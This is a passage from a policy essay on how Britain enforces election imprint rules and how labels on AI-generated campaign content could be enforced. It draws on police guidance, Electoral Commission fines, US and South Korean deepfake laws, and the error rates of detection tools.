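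The code is weakest on platforms. AI companies must try to preserve metadata when a user uploads marked content to their systems, but signatories that run a platform or search engine are only "encouraged" to preserve it. Preservation is therefore voluntary at one of the points where, judging by Indicator's results, marking is most likely to fail. If Parliament wants voters to benefit from machine-readable marks, it should require large platforms to preserve them and to show a label when they detect one.

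### What ink does better

An imprint has some of the same weaknesses as these marks. Someone can cut it off a leaflet, and a dishonest campaigner can print a false name and address. A content credential is clearly better against forgery and tampering because it has a digital signature, whereas a reader can't tell from a leaflet alone whether the printer it names produced it.

Any sighted reader can check whether a leaflet has an imprint by looking at it, without an account, an upload or a company's permission. A rival can photograph a leaflet that lacks one and send the picture to the police. With a credential or watermark, ordinary users can't tell by looking whether the mark is there unless the platform shows a label. Compliance is then left to software companies, and outsiders have to run experiments like Indicator's to find out whether they are complying.

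A missing imprint is also stronger evidence than a missing provenance mark. Print law requires an imprint on every leaflet that promotes a candidate, so such a leaflet without one suggests that someone broke the law. A picture without a provenance mark could be a genuine photograph, or an AI image that has lost its mark or never had one.

A rough calculation shows how little a voter can learn from a missing label. If 200 of 1,000 campaign pictures on a platform are AI-made, and the platform labels a third of those and none of the others, 133 of the 933 unlabelled pictures are AI-made. The missing label therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 20% to about 14%, or to nearly 18% at Instagram's labelling rate in the March audit. Forgers weaken the inference further, because they have good reason to choose a tool that adds no mark.

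### Openly downloadable models

Forgers have plenty of such tools. A company that runs a generator on its own computers can mark every picture before the user receives it, but companies don't always do so. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the version of OpenAI's Sora video generator for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor content credentials. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora.

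A downloadable image model adds a watermark like SynthID only if the person running it also runs the encoder. Similarly, Google offers its text watermark for use with Transformers, a popular software library for running models, but the library adds the mark only if the user supplies a watermarking configuration when generating text.

The first draft of the EU code suggested building the mark into the model during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The final version only encourages model developers to provide watermarking at the model level. It also tells providers to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, but providers of open-source systems need only mention this as good practice in their documentation. Black Forest Labs, which publishes downloadable image models, has signed the code, but that does not bind a campaigner who runs a modified copy on a laptop.

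While older and altered models remain in circulation, the lack of a mark won't show that a picture is real, so campaigners who want voters to believe a real photograph need evidence of where it came from. Some cameras can attach a content credential when they take a picture, and editing programs can add later changes to it. If the Scottish National Party had kept such a record for its photograph of Swinney, it could have published the file and shown its critics both the original shot and the edit to the billboard.

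## Enforcing imprints: the UK record

In the 2024 audit, nearly a third of the digital items that needed an imprint had none. Yet police officers and Electoral Commission officials told government evaluators that they had dealt with digital imprint breaches at that election only by giving advice. They reported no formal investigations or penalties. Advice may have been all that campaigners needed, or they may have faced almost no consequences for breaking the rules.

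### Who receives a complaint

A candidate in England who finds a rival's leaflet without an imprint can report it to the police or the Electoral Commission, but which of them must deal with it depends on what the leaflet promotes. According to the College of Policing's official guidance for officers, *Investigating electoral malpractice*, the police handle printed material for or against a particular candidate. The Commission handles material about parties and groups of candidates, such as everyone who supports a certain policy.

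Responsibility for digital material is divided similarly, except that the police also deal with posts about elected office-holders, future candidates and recall petitions. If a campaign omits the imprint from two posts, one asking people to elect a ward candidate and the other asking them to vote for her party, the police deal with the first and the Commission with the second.

Each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales has a "single point of contact", an officer who deals with election offences. Because people anywhere can see an online post, several forces may receive complaints about it. The guidance tells forces to log every reported digital imprint offence on the Police National Database so officers elsewhere can find it.

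In 2024 the Commission also received complaints about digital material through a form on its website. Most of what is known about them comes from the *Electoral Integrity Programme Evaluation Year 2 Report*, which the research company IFF Research produced for the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. Police officers told the evaluators that most of the reports they saw came from campaigners and few from the public. A Commission official said many complaints were candidates reporting each other.

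When the evaluators asked voters how they would report a missing imprint, they often said they would use the social media site's report button. Platforms do not enforce imprint law, so such a report might never reach anyone who does. One voter thought of the police but suspected they "wouldn't be that interested".

### What the police do with it

The officer handling the complaint first obtains the original leaflet and checks whether it breaks the rules. The officer then records the allegation and looks for earlier breaches by the same campaigner or other allegations against them. If there are any, the force considers investigating and sending a full report to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which makes all charging decisions in these cases. The CPS must also approve any caution, a formal warning that the police give to someone who admits an offence.

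If the breach looks like a first offence committed out of ignorance, the force may send the candidate an advice letter instead. The letter explains the law and the candidate's liability, and confirms the police will take no further action this time. It also warns that this breach could help to justify a prosecution if the police find another. The guidance suggests sending a similar letter to the printer or promoter.

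Officers start by assuming that most campaigners who break the imprint rules do so out of ignorance. That is plausible for a volunteer's first leaflet, but an officer who expects ignorance may not look hard for evidence of intent.

Prosecutors have similar instructions. According to Law & Religion UK's *The Regulation of the Campaign and Electoral Offences* (2015), CPS guidance favours prosecuting major breaches, but allows for a caution or advice if the offence was technical, was a genuine mistake or could not have influenced the result. A missing imprint seems very unlikely to decide an election, so many cases will qualify for lenient treatment on the last ground, even if the campaigner left the imprint off deliberately.

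This approach fits a wider police principle, stated in the College of Policing's *Core principles and legislation* (2014), that "prevention is better than prosecution". The same document warns that public confidence can suffer when people think the police have responded ineffectively to a complaint.

### From an advice letter to a lost seat

Prosecutors normally have one year from the offence to begin a case, although a court can extend this to two years in exceptional circumstances. For printed material, they can charge the printer as well as the campaigners.

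The *Representation of the People Act 1983* sets the maximum fine for a missing printed imprint at "level 5 on the standard scale". That has meant an unlimited fine in England and Wales since 2015, but it still means £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Press reports sometimes give the £5,000 figure for English cases too.

Anyone who relies on the statutory defence has to prove it. The College of Policing says prompt correction can count towards the reasonable steps the defence requires. A campaigner who notices a missing imprint and adds it the same day is therefore in a stronger position than one who waits for a complaint.

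A candidate or election agent who breaches the imprint rules commits an illegal practice. Besides any financial penalty, a conviction bars them from elected office for three years. A rival or voter can also challenge the election in an election court by filing a petition, normally within 21 days of the result. The court can declare a winning candidate's election void because of an illegal practice by the candidate or the agent.

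For candidate material, then, the authorities have few options between a warning and a criminal case that could remove an elected politician from office. A police officer might reasonably hesitate to start such a case over one leaflet.

### An honest mistake in Gorton and Denton

Section 167 of the 1983 Act lets a court excuse an illegal practice. The applicant must show that it arose from inadvertence, an accidental miscalculation or a similar reasonable cause, and that they acted in good faith. The section also applies to breaches unrelated to imprints. In *Finch & Anor v Richardson*, a High Court judgment held by the National Archives, a candidate who had won by 126 votes to 102 sought relief for overspending.

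Voters in the February 2026 Gorton and Denton by-election, in Greater Manchester, received what looked like a handwritten letter from a "concerned neighbour", 74-year-old Patricia Clegg, explaining why she had switched from Labour to Reform UK. Reform had commissioned and distributed the letter, but it carried no imprint to show this. When The Mill, a Manchester news site, asked about the omission, the party blamed its printer.

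The letter promoted a particular candidate, so the Commission said the omission was a matter for the police. Greater Manchester Police said it would investigate, according to The Guardian's *Reform faces police investigation over ‘concerned neighbour’ byelection letters*.

The candidate, Matt Goodwin, and his agent, Adam Rawlinson, applied to the High Court for relief without waiting to see whether they would be charged. Their barrister said the campaign had checked several drafts, all with the imprint, before the printer changed the font at the last minute and pushed the imprint off the bottom of the page. The printer, Hardings, then sent about 81,000 copies to voters without the campaign checking them again. Hardings accepted full responsibility, and Prolific North's *Printer takes the flak as Reform UK does “nothing wrong”* reported that the company had apologised.

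Mr Justice Butcher ruled on 25 February, the day before polling. According to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court grants relief to by-election candidate over 81,000 leaflets missing imprint*, he found that omitting the imprint was an illegal practice but granted relief because the omission was inadvertent and the applicants had acted in good faith. Lawyers for the acting returning officer, who ran the election, attended but made no argument. According to Newswav's *Reform by election candidate escapes 5k fine for leaflet rules breach*, nobody else was represented, so no rival challenged the campaign's account at the hearing.

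Goodwin came second, but if he had won, the ruling would have protected him from losing the seat over the letter. The ruling covered only him and Rawlinson, so prosecutors could in principle charge Hardings until the one-year limit expires in early 2027.

Relief seems fair on this evidence. The campaign had supplied artwork with an imprint and approved a proof that included one, but the printer, who is supposed to check for the imprint, cut it off. Relief did not help the voters who thought the letter was a neighbour's own work.

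An AI label could disappear in the same way if a designer or printer cropped a labelled picture after the campaign approved it. A labelling law would need similar relief for honest campaigners, and Parliament could limit it to those who publish a correction that reaches roughly the same audience.

Even perfect enforcement would not have prevented a similar letter in an earlier by-election. *Reform ordered to pay Electoral Commission fine over campaign material rule breaches* (Barber, 2026) describes a letter that Reform sent in Caerphilly in October 2025 in the name of a supposed neighbour, an elderly "lifelong Labour voter". Small print identified it as Reform's election material, but residents still called it deceptive because they didn't know who the neighbour was.

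### What happens to cases reported to the police

The Commission collects figures from every UK police force on alleged election offences. The table gives totals for all such offences, from forged nomination papers to false statements about candidates, so the numbers for imprints alone would be much smaller. A dash marks a figure not included here.

| Period | Alleged cases | No further action | Advice or local resolution | Cautions | Court cases |
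|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 268 | 99 | 61 | At least 1, over an imprint | 1 under way at the end of the year |
| 2013 | 179 | – | 42 | 5 | 3 convictions |
| 2016 | 260 | – | – | 6 | – |
| 2019 to 2023 | 1,462 | – | – | 4 | 11 convictions |

One case in the 2011 data, about a campaign leaflet's imprint, had ended in a caution by the end of that year, Local Government Lawyer reported. The only case then in court concerned someone accused of voting in another person's name. Another 61 were still under investigation or awaiting prosecutors' advice.

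None of the three convictions for 2013, all described by Local Government Lawyer, involved an imprint. Two candidates had used false signatures on nomination forms, and a third had failed to reveal a criminal conviction. The 2016 totals in Local Government Lawyer's *Police recorded 260 cases of alleged electoral fraud last year, reveals watchdog* were provisional, because 40 cases remained under investigation and five more were waiting for prosecutors' advice.

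At least three of the 11 convictions that The Independent reported for 2019 to 2023 concerned postal votes or tampering with ballot papers. Imprint offences therefore account for at most eight convictions and four cautions across the UK in those five years, and probably fewer. The period included a general election and several rounds of local elections.

The table stops before the 2024 general election. The Electoral Commission (2025) wrote to MPs about its 2024 data in March 2025. Jeremy Wright, the MP who answers questions in Parliament for the committee that oversees the Commission, told the Commons in March 2026 that the Commission expected to publish the 2025 data by the end of that month. Wright (2026) explained in *Elections* that the published data are broken down by police force, not by local authority.

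These figures are a poor guide to how many people break the rules, because rivals make many of the complaints, some of which are mistaken, and an advice letter can follow either a serious breach or a trivial one. They are better evidence of what a campaigner risks. From 2019 to 2023, there was about one caution or conviction for every hundred alleged cases.

### The Commission's fines

The Commission can currently fine a party up to £20,000 without going to court. The fine is a civil sanction, so it produces no criminal conviction or disqualification.

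In October 2026 the Commission announced that it had fined Reform UK over missing imprints. The party's accounts on X, Instagram and LinkedIn had lacked them from at least November 2025 to January 2026, and in February it had run an advert in the *Telegraph* without one. *Reform UK handed fine after breaking electoral law* (Herbert, 2026) reports that the fine was initially £1,750. The party missed the payment deadline, and the fine rose by a quarter to £2,187.50, which it has since paid.

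The *Telegraph* advert also shows that the boundary between the two enforcers can be uncertain. It promoted one politician, Robert Jenrick, so it might at first have looked like candidate material, which the police handle. The Commission concluded that its purpose was to promote Reform and the party's candidates in the coming May elections, which made it party material.

Reform could not easily blame a printer this time, since adding a line to three profiles takes a few minutes. Barber notes that the party had also circulated a leaflet without an imprint in Wirral West before the 2024 general election. The final penalty was about 11% of the maximum. A sum that small seems unlikely to change a national party's habits, though the publicity may have bothered it more.

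The Commission has also been concluding far fewer investigations into party funding and spending. *Credible Deterrence* (2026), a report by the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption, estimates that the number has fallen by 89% since 2019, and the value of the Commission's fines by 92%. These figures concern political finance, so they don't show that the Commission has neglected imprints. Fewer cases could also mean that parties are behaving better. But the figures give reason to doubt that a campaigner would expect the Commission to impose a fine for a lesser breach such as a missing imprint.

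Criminal enforcement of electoral finance law has also been weak. Spotlight on Corruption found that the highest criminal fine ever imposed for breaking that law was £6,000, and that nobody had gone to prison for it. The Metropolitan Police's electoral fraud unit has received 50 to 60 allegations about political funding since 2023. None of the referrals to the unit over the two main political finance offences led to a criminal investigation.

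### The official evaluation of 2024

The government's evaluators tested five claims about the new digital imprint rules. They concluded that the police and the Commission had enforced the rules consistently, and that the authorities had found, investigated and sanctioned breaches "as appropriate". They found that campaigners were aware of the rules but often misunderstood them. They reached no firm conclusion on whether imprints had helped the Commission enforce spending limits, or whether public perceptions of campaigning had held steady or improved.

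Some evidence suggests that enforcement was consistent. The police and the Commission both gave advice in every case, officers from different forces met weekly to compare approaches, and the Commission used a single form for complaints. But a Commission official said that many of the specialist officers had struggled with the rules. In a survey after the election, some had asked whether imprints applied to social media, where most digital campaign material appears. If every case ends in advice, enforcement will look consistent even when officers are unsure of the law.

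A Commission official said that campaigners had followed advice immediately in "all but two cases", which is the best evidence that advice worked. The officials and officers saw most breaches as misunderstandings, and nobody interviewed described a deliberate refusal to comply. A Commission official also thought that formal enforcement would have been disproportionate for people new to the rules, which is a fair argument for a first election.

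The Commission did not systematically follow up most of its advice. Officials said they lacked the staff, so they concentrated on the first contact with campaigners and checked only sporadically afterwards. The evaluators acknowledged a risk of bias because the people they interviewed had enforced the rules themselves. They still described compliance after advice as high, but gave no count of how many campaigners had received advice or how many posts had changed.

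Officials put the number of reports "consistently at double figures daily". If that rate held for the 43 days from the prime minister calling the election to polling day, the Commission received at least 430. Many came from people who had misunderstood the rules. Staff had no time to tell them so, and some kept reporting lawful material, which staff then had to examine. A short automatic reply explaining the decision might have saved the Commission more time than it took.

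The evidence on campaigners is the weakest. MHCLG's summary, *Electoral Integrity Programme evaluation* (2025), states that the evaluators did not collect campaigners' own views. They relied partly on a Commission survey in which 86% of the candidates who responded said they understood the requirement and 69% said it was easy to meet. But Commission officials and police officers recalled low compliance early in the campaign.

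Both could be true if candidates were confident about rules they had misread. One official found it hard to explain that paying Facebook to boost an ordinary post changes the legal test for whether it needs an imprint. Another pointed out that the guidance does not go through each platform's features, so campaigners had to work out for themselves where an imprint would fit.

In a survey of adults in Great Britain, 31% were very or fairly certain that they could identify who had promoted digital campaign material, while 39% were not very or not at all certain. Nobody had asked the question before the rules took effect, so the survey cannot show whether imprints made a difference. In Scotland, where some digital campaign material has needed an imprint since the 2014 independence referendum, 24% were certain and 44% were not. Familiarity with the rules had evidently not made Scots more confident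 than other voters, although the gap may have had other causes.

In interviews, voters liked the idea of digital imprints once they had seen examples, but most doubted that imprints would make campaigning more transparent. Several worried about fake accounts and doctored images, and better enforcement of the existing rules would not address the concern about images.

### Moving enforcement to the Commission

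The Representation of the People Bill would make the Commission the primary enforcer of all imprint rules, for candidates as well as parties. The Commission could still refer cases to the police for criminal investigation. The UK Government argues that the current division of enforcement causes confusion and "risks of disproportionality".

The second problem seems more serious. A single website could redirect complaints to the right enforcer without any change in the law. But if the police have few options between an advice letter and a prosecution that threatens someone's political career, they will usually choose the letter. A civil fine of a few hundred pounds would be a more proportionate response to a candidate who ignored a first warning.

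The maximum fine would also rise from £20,000 to £500,000, according to Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill*, and the Commission would be allowed to share information with certain other authorities. Separately, the government plans to let the Commission handle most administrative election offences through civil sanctions, so that fewer go to the criminal courts.

A £500,000 fine would be large for almost any campaigner, but Spotlight on Corruption calculates that it is only 1.7% to 2.1% of what each of the two largest parties spends on a campaign. This implies budgets of roughly £24 million to £29 million. A fine the size of Reform's would be less than 0.01% of a £24 million budget. The higher ceiling will therefore make little difference to imprint enforcement if the Commission continues to fine parties a couple of thousand pounds.

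The Commission would also take over the candidate complaints that police forces now handle, although it struggled to follow up its own in 2024. Its critics want it to have stronger powers. *Why won't Labour give the Electoral Commission some teeth?* (Unlock Democracy and Jeffrey, 2026) cites the Rycroft Review, an independent review of foreign financial interference in UK politics, which found "gaps and inadequacies" in the Commission's enforcement powers. For imprints, the shortage of staff looks like the more immediate problem. Even if the Commission could fine every careless candidate, it would probably keep sending advice unless it had staff to check whether candidates corrected their posts.

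### Does advice work, or do breaches cost too little?

Advice probably works for candidates and volunteers who don't know the rules. They have little reason to leave off an imprint, since it costs nothing to add, and the officials' accounts of quick corrections in 2024 are believable. Prosecuting such people would deter others from standing, particularly in local contests, where the agent may be a friend helping in their spare time.

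This explanation fits national parties less well, because they have compliance staff and their officials have had years to learn the rules. If a party can expect a warning for its first breach and a small fine for a later one, it has little reason to pay someone to check every account. If one missing imprint in 50 led to a fine of £1,750, each omission would cost the party £35 on average, less than a lawyer charges for an hour.

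Reform's conduct in 2026 suggests that campaigners respond to what they stand to lose. Goodwin and his agent were before a High Court judge within weeks when a missing imprint endangered his eligibility for office, but the party missed the deadline for paying a £1,750 fine from the Commission. This is only one party, and the Commission declined to comment on why the payment was late.

Advice also comes too late for many voters. If a party corrects a post on the Tuesday before polling day, people who saw it on Monday are unlikely to look again. A missing imprint usually does modest harm, because the party's name is often obvious from the account. But a letter that poses as a neighbour's, or a fake video that voters take for real, may do most of its damage before anyone complains. An advice-first policy therefore suits AI labels only where a missing label is unlikely to mislead anyone seriously.

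The Commission could settle much of the argument by recording and publishing how many complaints it upheld, how long campaigners took to correct their material, and how many broke the rules again. The police already check for repeat breaches when they receive a complaint. If campaigners rarely break the rules again after receiving advice, there is little case for fining first offenders. If the same parties keep breaking them, the Commission should stop sending letters and impose fines large enough to matter to them.

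## Enforcing AI labels: the record so far

A police officer can tell from a leaflet alone that its imprint is missing, but a missing AI label on a picture would be a breach only if AI had made or altered the picture. Somebody would have to prove that, and the campaigner could reply that the picture was a photograph.

Campaigners also have more to gain from leaving off an AI label than from leaving off an imprint. An imprint rarely loses a party votes, which may be one reason so many campaigners added one as soon as officials told them to. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment in which voters found candidates less authentic and less trustworthy after seeing that the candidates' material was made partly with AI. A campaigner who expects that reaction, and doubts that anyone can prove the use of AI, has little reason to disclose it.

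### How often American campaigns disclose AI

The most detailed evidence comes from the same study, which covers 12,977 candidates in US federal, state and local elections from 2023 to 2025. The researchers collected text from campaign websites, emails and posts on X, and images almost entirely from X. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples as wholly or partly AI-written. GPT-5.4-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images as AI-made. The study left out video.

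Two of the researchers then examined 505 randomly chosen X posts with a flagged image and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform on any of them. Pangram had also flagged about 900 passages on the campaign websites, but a search of all the sites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" found only one disclosure, which did not specify which content AI had made.

Most state laws cover only deceptive content, and the researchers did not try to judge which of the 505 posts were deceptive, so the figure is not a count of breaches of the law.

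The study also tested whether state laws on AI in elections affected how much AI content campaigns produced. The researchers scored each campaign from 0 to 1 for the amount of its content that appeared to be AI-made. They then compared scores in the same state before and after its law took effect, allowing for changes elsewhere. Across all offices, the estimated difference was -0.018 (95% confidence interval -0.059 to 0.023), which is consistent with a small fall, a small rise or no change.

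Candidates for Congress did score 0.035 lower under a state law. But nearly all the congressional candidates in the study stood in November 2024, so the before-and-after comparison appears to depend on a handful of special elections and deserves little weight. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about labelling, because a campaign can obey a labelling law without making any less AI content.

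### What a detector's flag is worth

The researchers checked GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them AI-made. False alarms on real images made up 5.2% of the whole sample, and AI images that the model missed made up another 16.5%. Those percentages make the tool look better than it was, because each type of error could occur in only half of the images:

- 5.2% of 340 is about 18 false alarms. Only the 170 real images could cause one, so the model wrongly flagged 18 out of 170, or 10.6%.
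- 16.5% of 340 is about 56 misses. Only the 170 AI images could be missed, so the model missed 56 out of 170, or 32.9%, and caught the other 67.1%.

Suppose the Electoral Commission used this tool on 1,000 campaign images, of which 50 were AI-made. The tool would flag about 34 of the 50, but also about 101 of the 950 real photographs, so three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The table shows how the result varies with the proportion of AI images.

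| AI-made images per 1,000 | AI-made images flagged | Real images flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 105 | 6% |
| 50 | 34 | 101 | 25% |
| 200 | 134 | 85 | 61% |
| 500 | 335 | 53 | 86% |

The Commission can impose a civil fine only if it is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed an offence. A flag that is right a quarter of the time would not meet even the lower standard of "more likely than not". In the last row, where the mix of images matches the test, one flag in seven would still point to an innocent campaigner.

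A second detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With 50 AI images in 1,000 and the same error rates, both tools would flag about 22 AI images and 11 real ones, so a third of the double flags would be wrong. In practice, the two tools might misclassify the same pictures, such as heavily retouched portraits. Even with a much better detector, which missed nothing and wrongly flagged only 1% of real images, one flag in six would be wrong.

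The tool wrongly flagged 10.6% of real photographs in the test but flagged only 6.1% of all the campaign images, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the campaign images. Nobody knows how much lower. Assuming the tool still caught two-thirds of AI-generated images, about 85% of its flags were correct if the false-alarm rate was 1%, but only about 20% were if it was 5%. Many of the 505 posts without a disclosure may therefore contain ordinary photographs that needed none.

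Journalists and voters who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real should be equally cautious. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of them could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

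### Undisclosed adverts in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks American political advertising, has counted the AI videos that the academic study left out. By 11 October 2026, it had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than $137 million had been spent on them. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that over 70% of the videos had no disclosure. After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put total spending at $187 million.

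Disclosure seems to have become less common as the campaign went on. In the spring, Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* listed 33 AI adverts, of which 48%, or about 16, had a disclaimer. If those 33 are among the later 220, fewer than 50 of the 187 videos added since then (at most about 27%) had one. Campaigns may have grown less careful, or the researchers may have become better at spotting unlabelled adverts.

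The Wesleyan Media Project's search methods probably make disclosure look more common than it was. According to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers followed news reports, watched for AI visuals and searched for adverts with an AI disclaimer. The last method can find only labelled adverts, and all three may miss a convincing fake without a label. The project describes its count as a minimum.

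As with the X posts, a missing disclosure is not necessarily a breach. Federal law does not require AI labels on campaign adverts, and neither do many states. Some of the 220 videos used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. By contrast, an advert for Ken Paxton, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. A regulator would need to separate these two kinds of use before it could say how well campaigns were complying.

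### Penalties in the American states

By June 2026, more than 30 US states had some law on AI-generated media in political adverts, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. The penalties vary widely. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' list, New Mexico can fine a campaigner up to $1,000 per violation, to a maximum of $20,000, while Mississippi can imprison an offender for up to five years. In several states, the main remedy is for the injured candidate to sue. The list gives no penalty for Nevada, North Dakota or South Dakota.

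Colorado's civil penalty for an unlabelled deepfake is at least 10% of what the campaign paid to promote it, or at least $100 per violation if it paid nothing. A campaign that spends $1 million promoting one therefore faces a penalty of at least $100,000. Reform UK's £1,750 fine for missing imprints was not linked to the reach of its posts. A British labelling rule could usefully copy Colorado's formula for paid adverts.

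Hardly anyone has tested these penalties. The researchers found no litigation that would show which uses of AI the laws cover. In July 2026, Oregon's public broadcaster reported that the state was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost a Republican primary for Congress, had broken its disclosure law with a series of AI-generated videos (OPB, 2026). His was the test case for the law, which was already two years old and carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

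### South Korea removes far more than it punishes

South Korea has been much more active. Its election law, amended in December 2023, bans campaigning with deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote and requires a label on them at other times. The National Election Commission, which runs elections and monitors campaigning, can ask platforms to delete material and can report people to the police or prosecutors.

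South Korea's election commission requested the removal of 388 deepfake videos during the 2024 general election and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. *Deepfakes, real votes* reports that the commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 deepfake-related posts before the local elections of 3 June 2026. Over the same campaign, the authorities had issued 32 warnings, two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation.

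That is about one formal action for every 250 deletion requests. The ratio shows how much easier it is to ask for a post's removal than to build a case against whoever made it. It is an imprecise measure of leniency, because one person can publish many posts and most posters may be anonymous or abroad.

The commission filed its first criminal complaint in May 2025, against three people, including YouTubers, over false images of presidential candidates in prison uniforms (Asia Business Daily, *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*). The first fines followed in December, when a local election office in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each, about $3,400 (MLex, *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea*, 2025). These were probably labelling cases, because a missing label leads to an administrative fine,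 whereas breaking the 90-day ban is a crime. If so, South Korea took two years to fine anyone for leaving off the label.

South Korea's deletion figures are a poor measure of how many people obey a labelling rule. During the 90-day ban, even a clearly labelled deepfake is illegal, so officials don't need to check for a label. Britain could not achieve the same deletions with a labelling duty alone.

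South Korea has to identify deepfakes before it can remove them. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the interior ministry planned to use a government detection model in the June elections. If a lawful video is wrongly flagged, a removal request can take it down days before people vote.

### The Electoral Commission's detection pilot

Britain tried to detect deepfakes during the May 2026 elections, though it had no labelling law to enforce. The Electoral Commission worked with a Home Office innovation unit to monitor online content in England, Scotland and Wales from April to June. It looked for deepfake video and audio that could mislead voters about how to vote or that falsely depicted candidates. A human analyst had to review every possible deepfake before the Commission took any action.

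The Electoral Commission's software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. According to the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, staff judged ten seriously misleading and referred them to social media companies or the police (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Staff could easily check 147 posts, but they would have had about 300,000 to check if the software had wrongly flagged a tenth of real posts.

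Only one flag in 15 led to a referral, but the other 137 were not necessarily detection errors. Some may have been AI-made but harmless, or obvious jokes. It is less clear how many deepfakes the software missed. *Big Tech is failing our democracy* (Monaghan, 2026) reports that one person in ten surveyed after May's elections in England said they had seen a deepfake. The survey cannot show how many were missed, because many people could have seen the same few videos and some could have mistaken real footage for a fake.

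Rangarajan describes the approach as "perpetrator neutral". The Commission wants to tell candidates about a deepfake within three hours of its appearance, because deepfakes take about that long to go viral. Finding the person responsible usually takes weeks or months, if it is possible at all. Warning candidates first is sensible when a fake withdrawal announcement appears on the eve of polling, but the approach produces warnings and corrections rather than penalties.

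The Commission also cannot order a platform to remove a post and can only ask. Sarah Mackie, who heads the Commission in Scotland, said before the pilot that it wanted the power to order removal, and acknowledged that the software could not always give complete certainty (*Software tackling deepfakes to be piloted for Scottish and Welsh elections*). Ireland's experience suggests that requests alone may achieve little. Researchers flagged 85 posts as disinformation during its 2025 presidential election, and platforms acted on 13, according to The Irish Times' *Online platforms did not remove disinformation posts during 2025 presidential election* (2026).

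Referring a political deepfake to the police is no more certain to lead to enforcement. Mortimer notes that nobody in Britain appears to have been prosecuted for malicious communications over one. A labelling duty would give the police or the Electoral Commission a simpler offence to investigate because they would not have to prove malice, though they would still have to prove that AI was used.

### Evidence from AI providers

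An AI provider's watermark or account records are much stronger evidence than a flag from a general-purpose detector. Fact-checkers already look for watermarks. Full Fact (2026) told a parliamentary committee that it was checking for SynthID watermarks in images that candidates shared before the May elections.

A watermark or account record can confirm a suspicion that a campaigner used AI, but the absence of both does not rule it out, because a campaigner who runs a model privately may leave neither.

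### Sworn declarations

A regulator could instead ask campaigners to confirm that they labelled all the AI-made material they were required to label. Election agents in Britain already sign a declaration that their spending return is complete and correct, and knowingly signing a false one is a corrupt practice, the more serious category of election offence. Parliament could add the confirmation about AI labels to that declaration.

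The declaration would give agents a reason to ask designers and volunteers where pictures came from before publication, because the agents would have to sign it later. It would also make deliberate concealment riskier, because anyone who hid the use of AI would have to lie in a formal document. Investigators could look for evidence of the lie in messages, drafts and invoices without relying on an AI detector.

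A declaration alone, however, is only as reliable as the person who signs it, and this one would arrive weeks after polling day. For urgent complaints, the Commission would need the power to demand a signed answer within a day or so, along with the original photograph or recording. Honest campaigners could often comply in minutes, but some could not, because a supporter might have sent them a picture through a messaging app and deleted the original. A missing original should therefore prompt further questions rather than count as proof of guilt.

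### Spending returns

American data show that campaign spending records reveal little about the use of AI in campaign content. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined content from 129 candidates who had reported spending on AI tools. Detectors found no AI content from about half of them. Most had paid for tools that help with calls, messages or other routine work, and only four had paid for one that could generate images or graphics.

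The returns also miss people who use free tools, and campaigns whose consultants use AI on their behalf. In Britain, an agent might report a £400 payment to a designer without knowing that the designer had generated the pictures with AI. Itemised reporting would help somewhat. Washington State requires campaigns to disclose the suppliers and amounts paid for political adverts that use synthetic media. An investigator could use such a record to identify which supplier to question, but not to determine whether a particular picture needed a label.

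### Platform labels

Platforms can label a post while voters are still looking at it, which none of the other methods can do. Their decisions are inconsistent, though, even when nobody disputes the use of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice on a parody that showed Donald Trump as a baby. A more sophisticated AI video from Senator John Cornyn, which portrayed a rival as a "show dog", had no disclosure, although its viewers probably had more need of one.

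Platforms may also apply a narrower rule than the law would. Monaghan describes an AI-generated video that falsely showed a Scottish Labour councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees. Meta left it online and argued that it did not need an AI label. The company's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, eventually ordered Meta to remove the video. If British law had required campaigners to label only what Meta judged to need a label, whoever published that video would not have had to label it.

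Platforms are more useful as record-keepers. Meta requires election advertisers to disclose AI-altered content and stores the adverts in a public library. An investigator who found an undisclosed fake there could compare the advertiser's declaration with the evidence and see when the advert ran and how much was spent on it, but unpaid posts leave no such record.

### Building a case without a detector

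For the most harmful fakes, an investigator can often start by checking whether the event shown took place. If a picture shows a clinic with broken windows, anyone can walk past and see that they are intact, and a councillor can say where she was when she supposedly made a speech. This does not prove that AI made the picture, since someone could have altered it by hand or used a photograph of a different building. But it gives the investigator good reason to demand the original file and a signed explanation from the promoter, whose name should be in the imprint.

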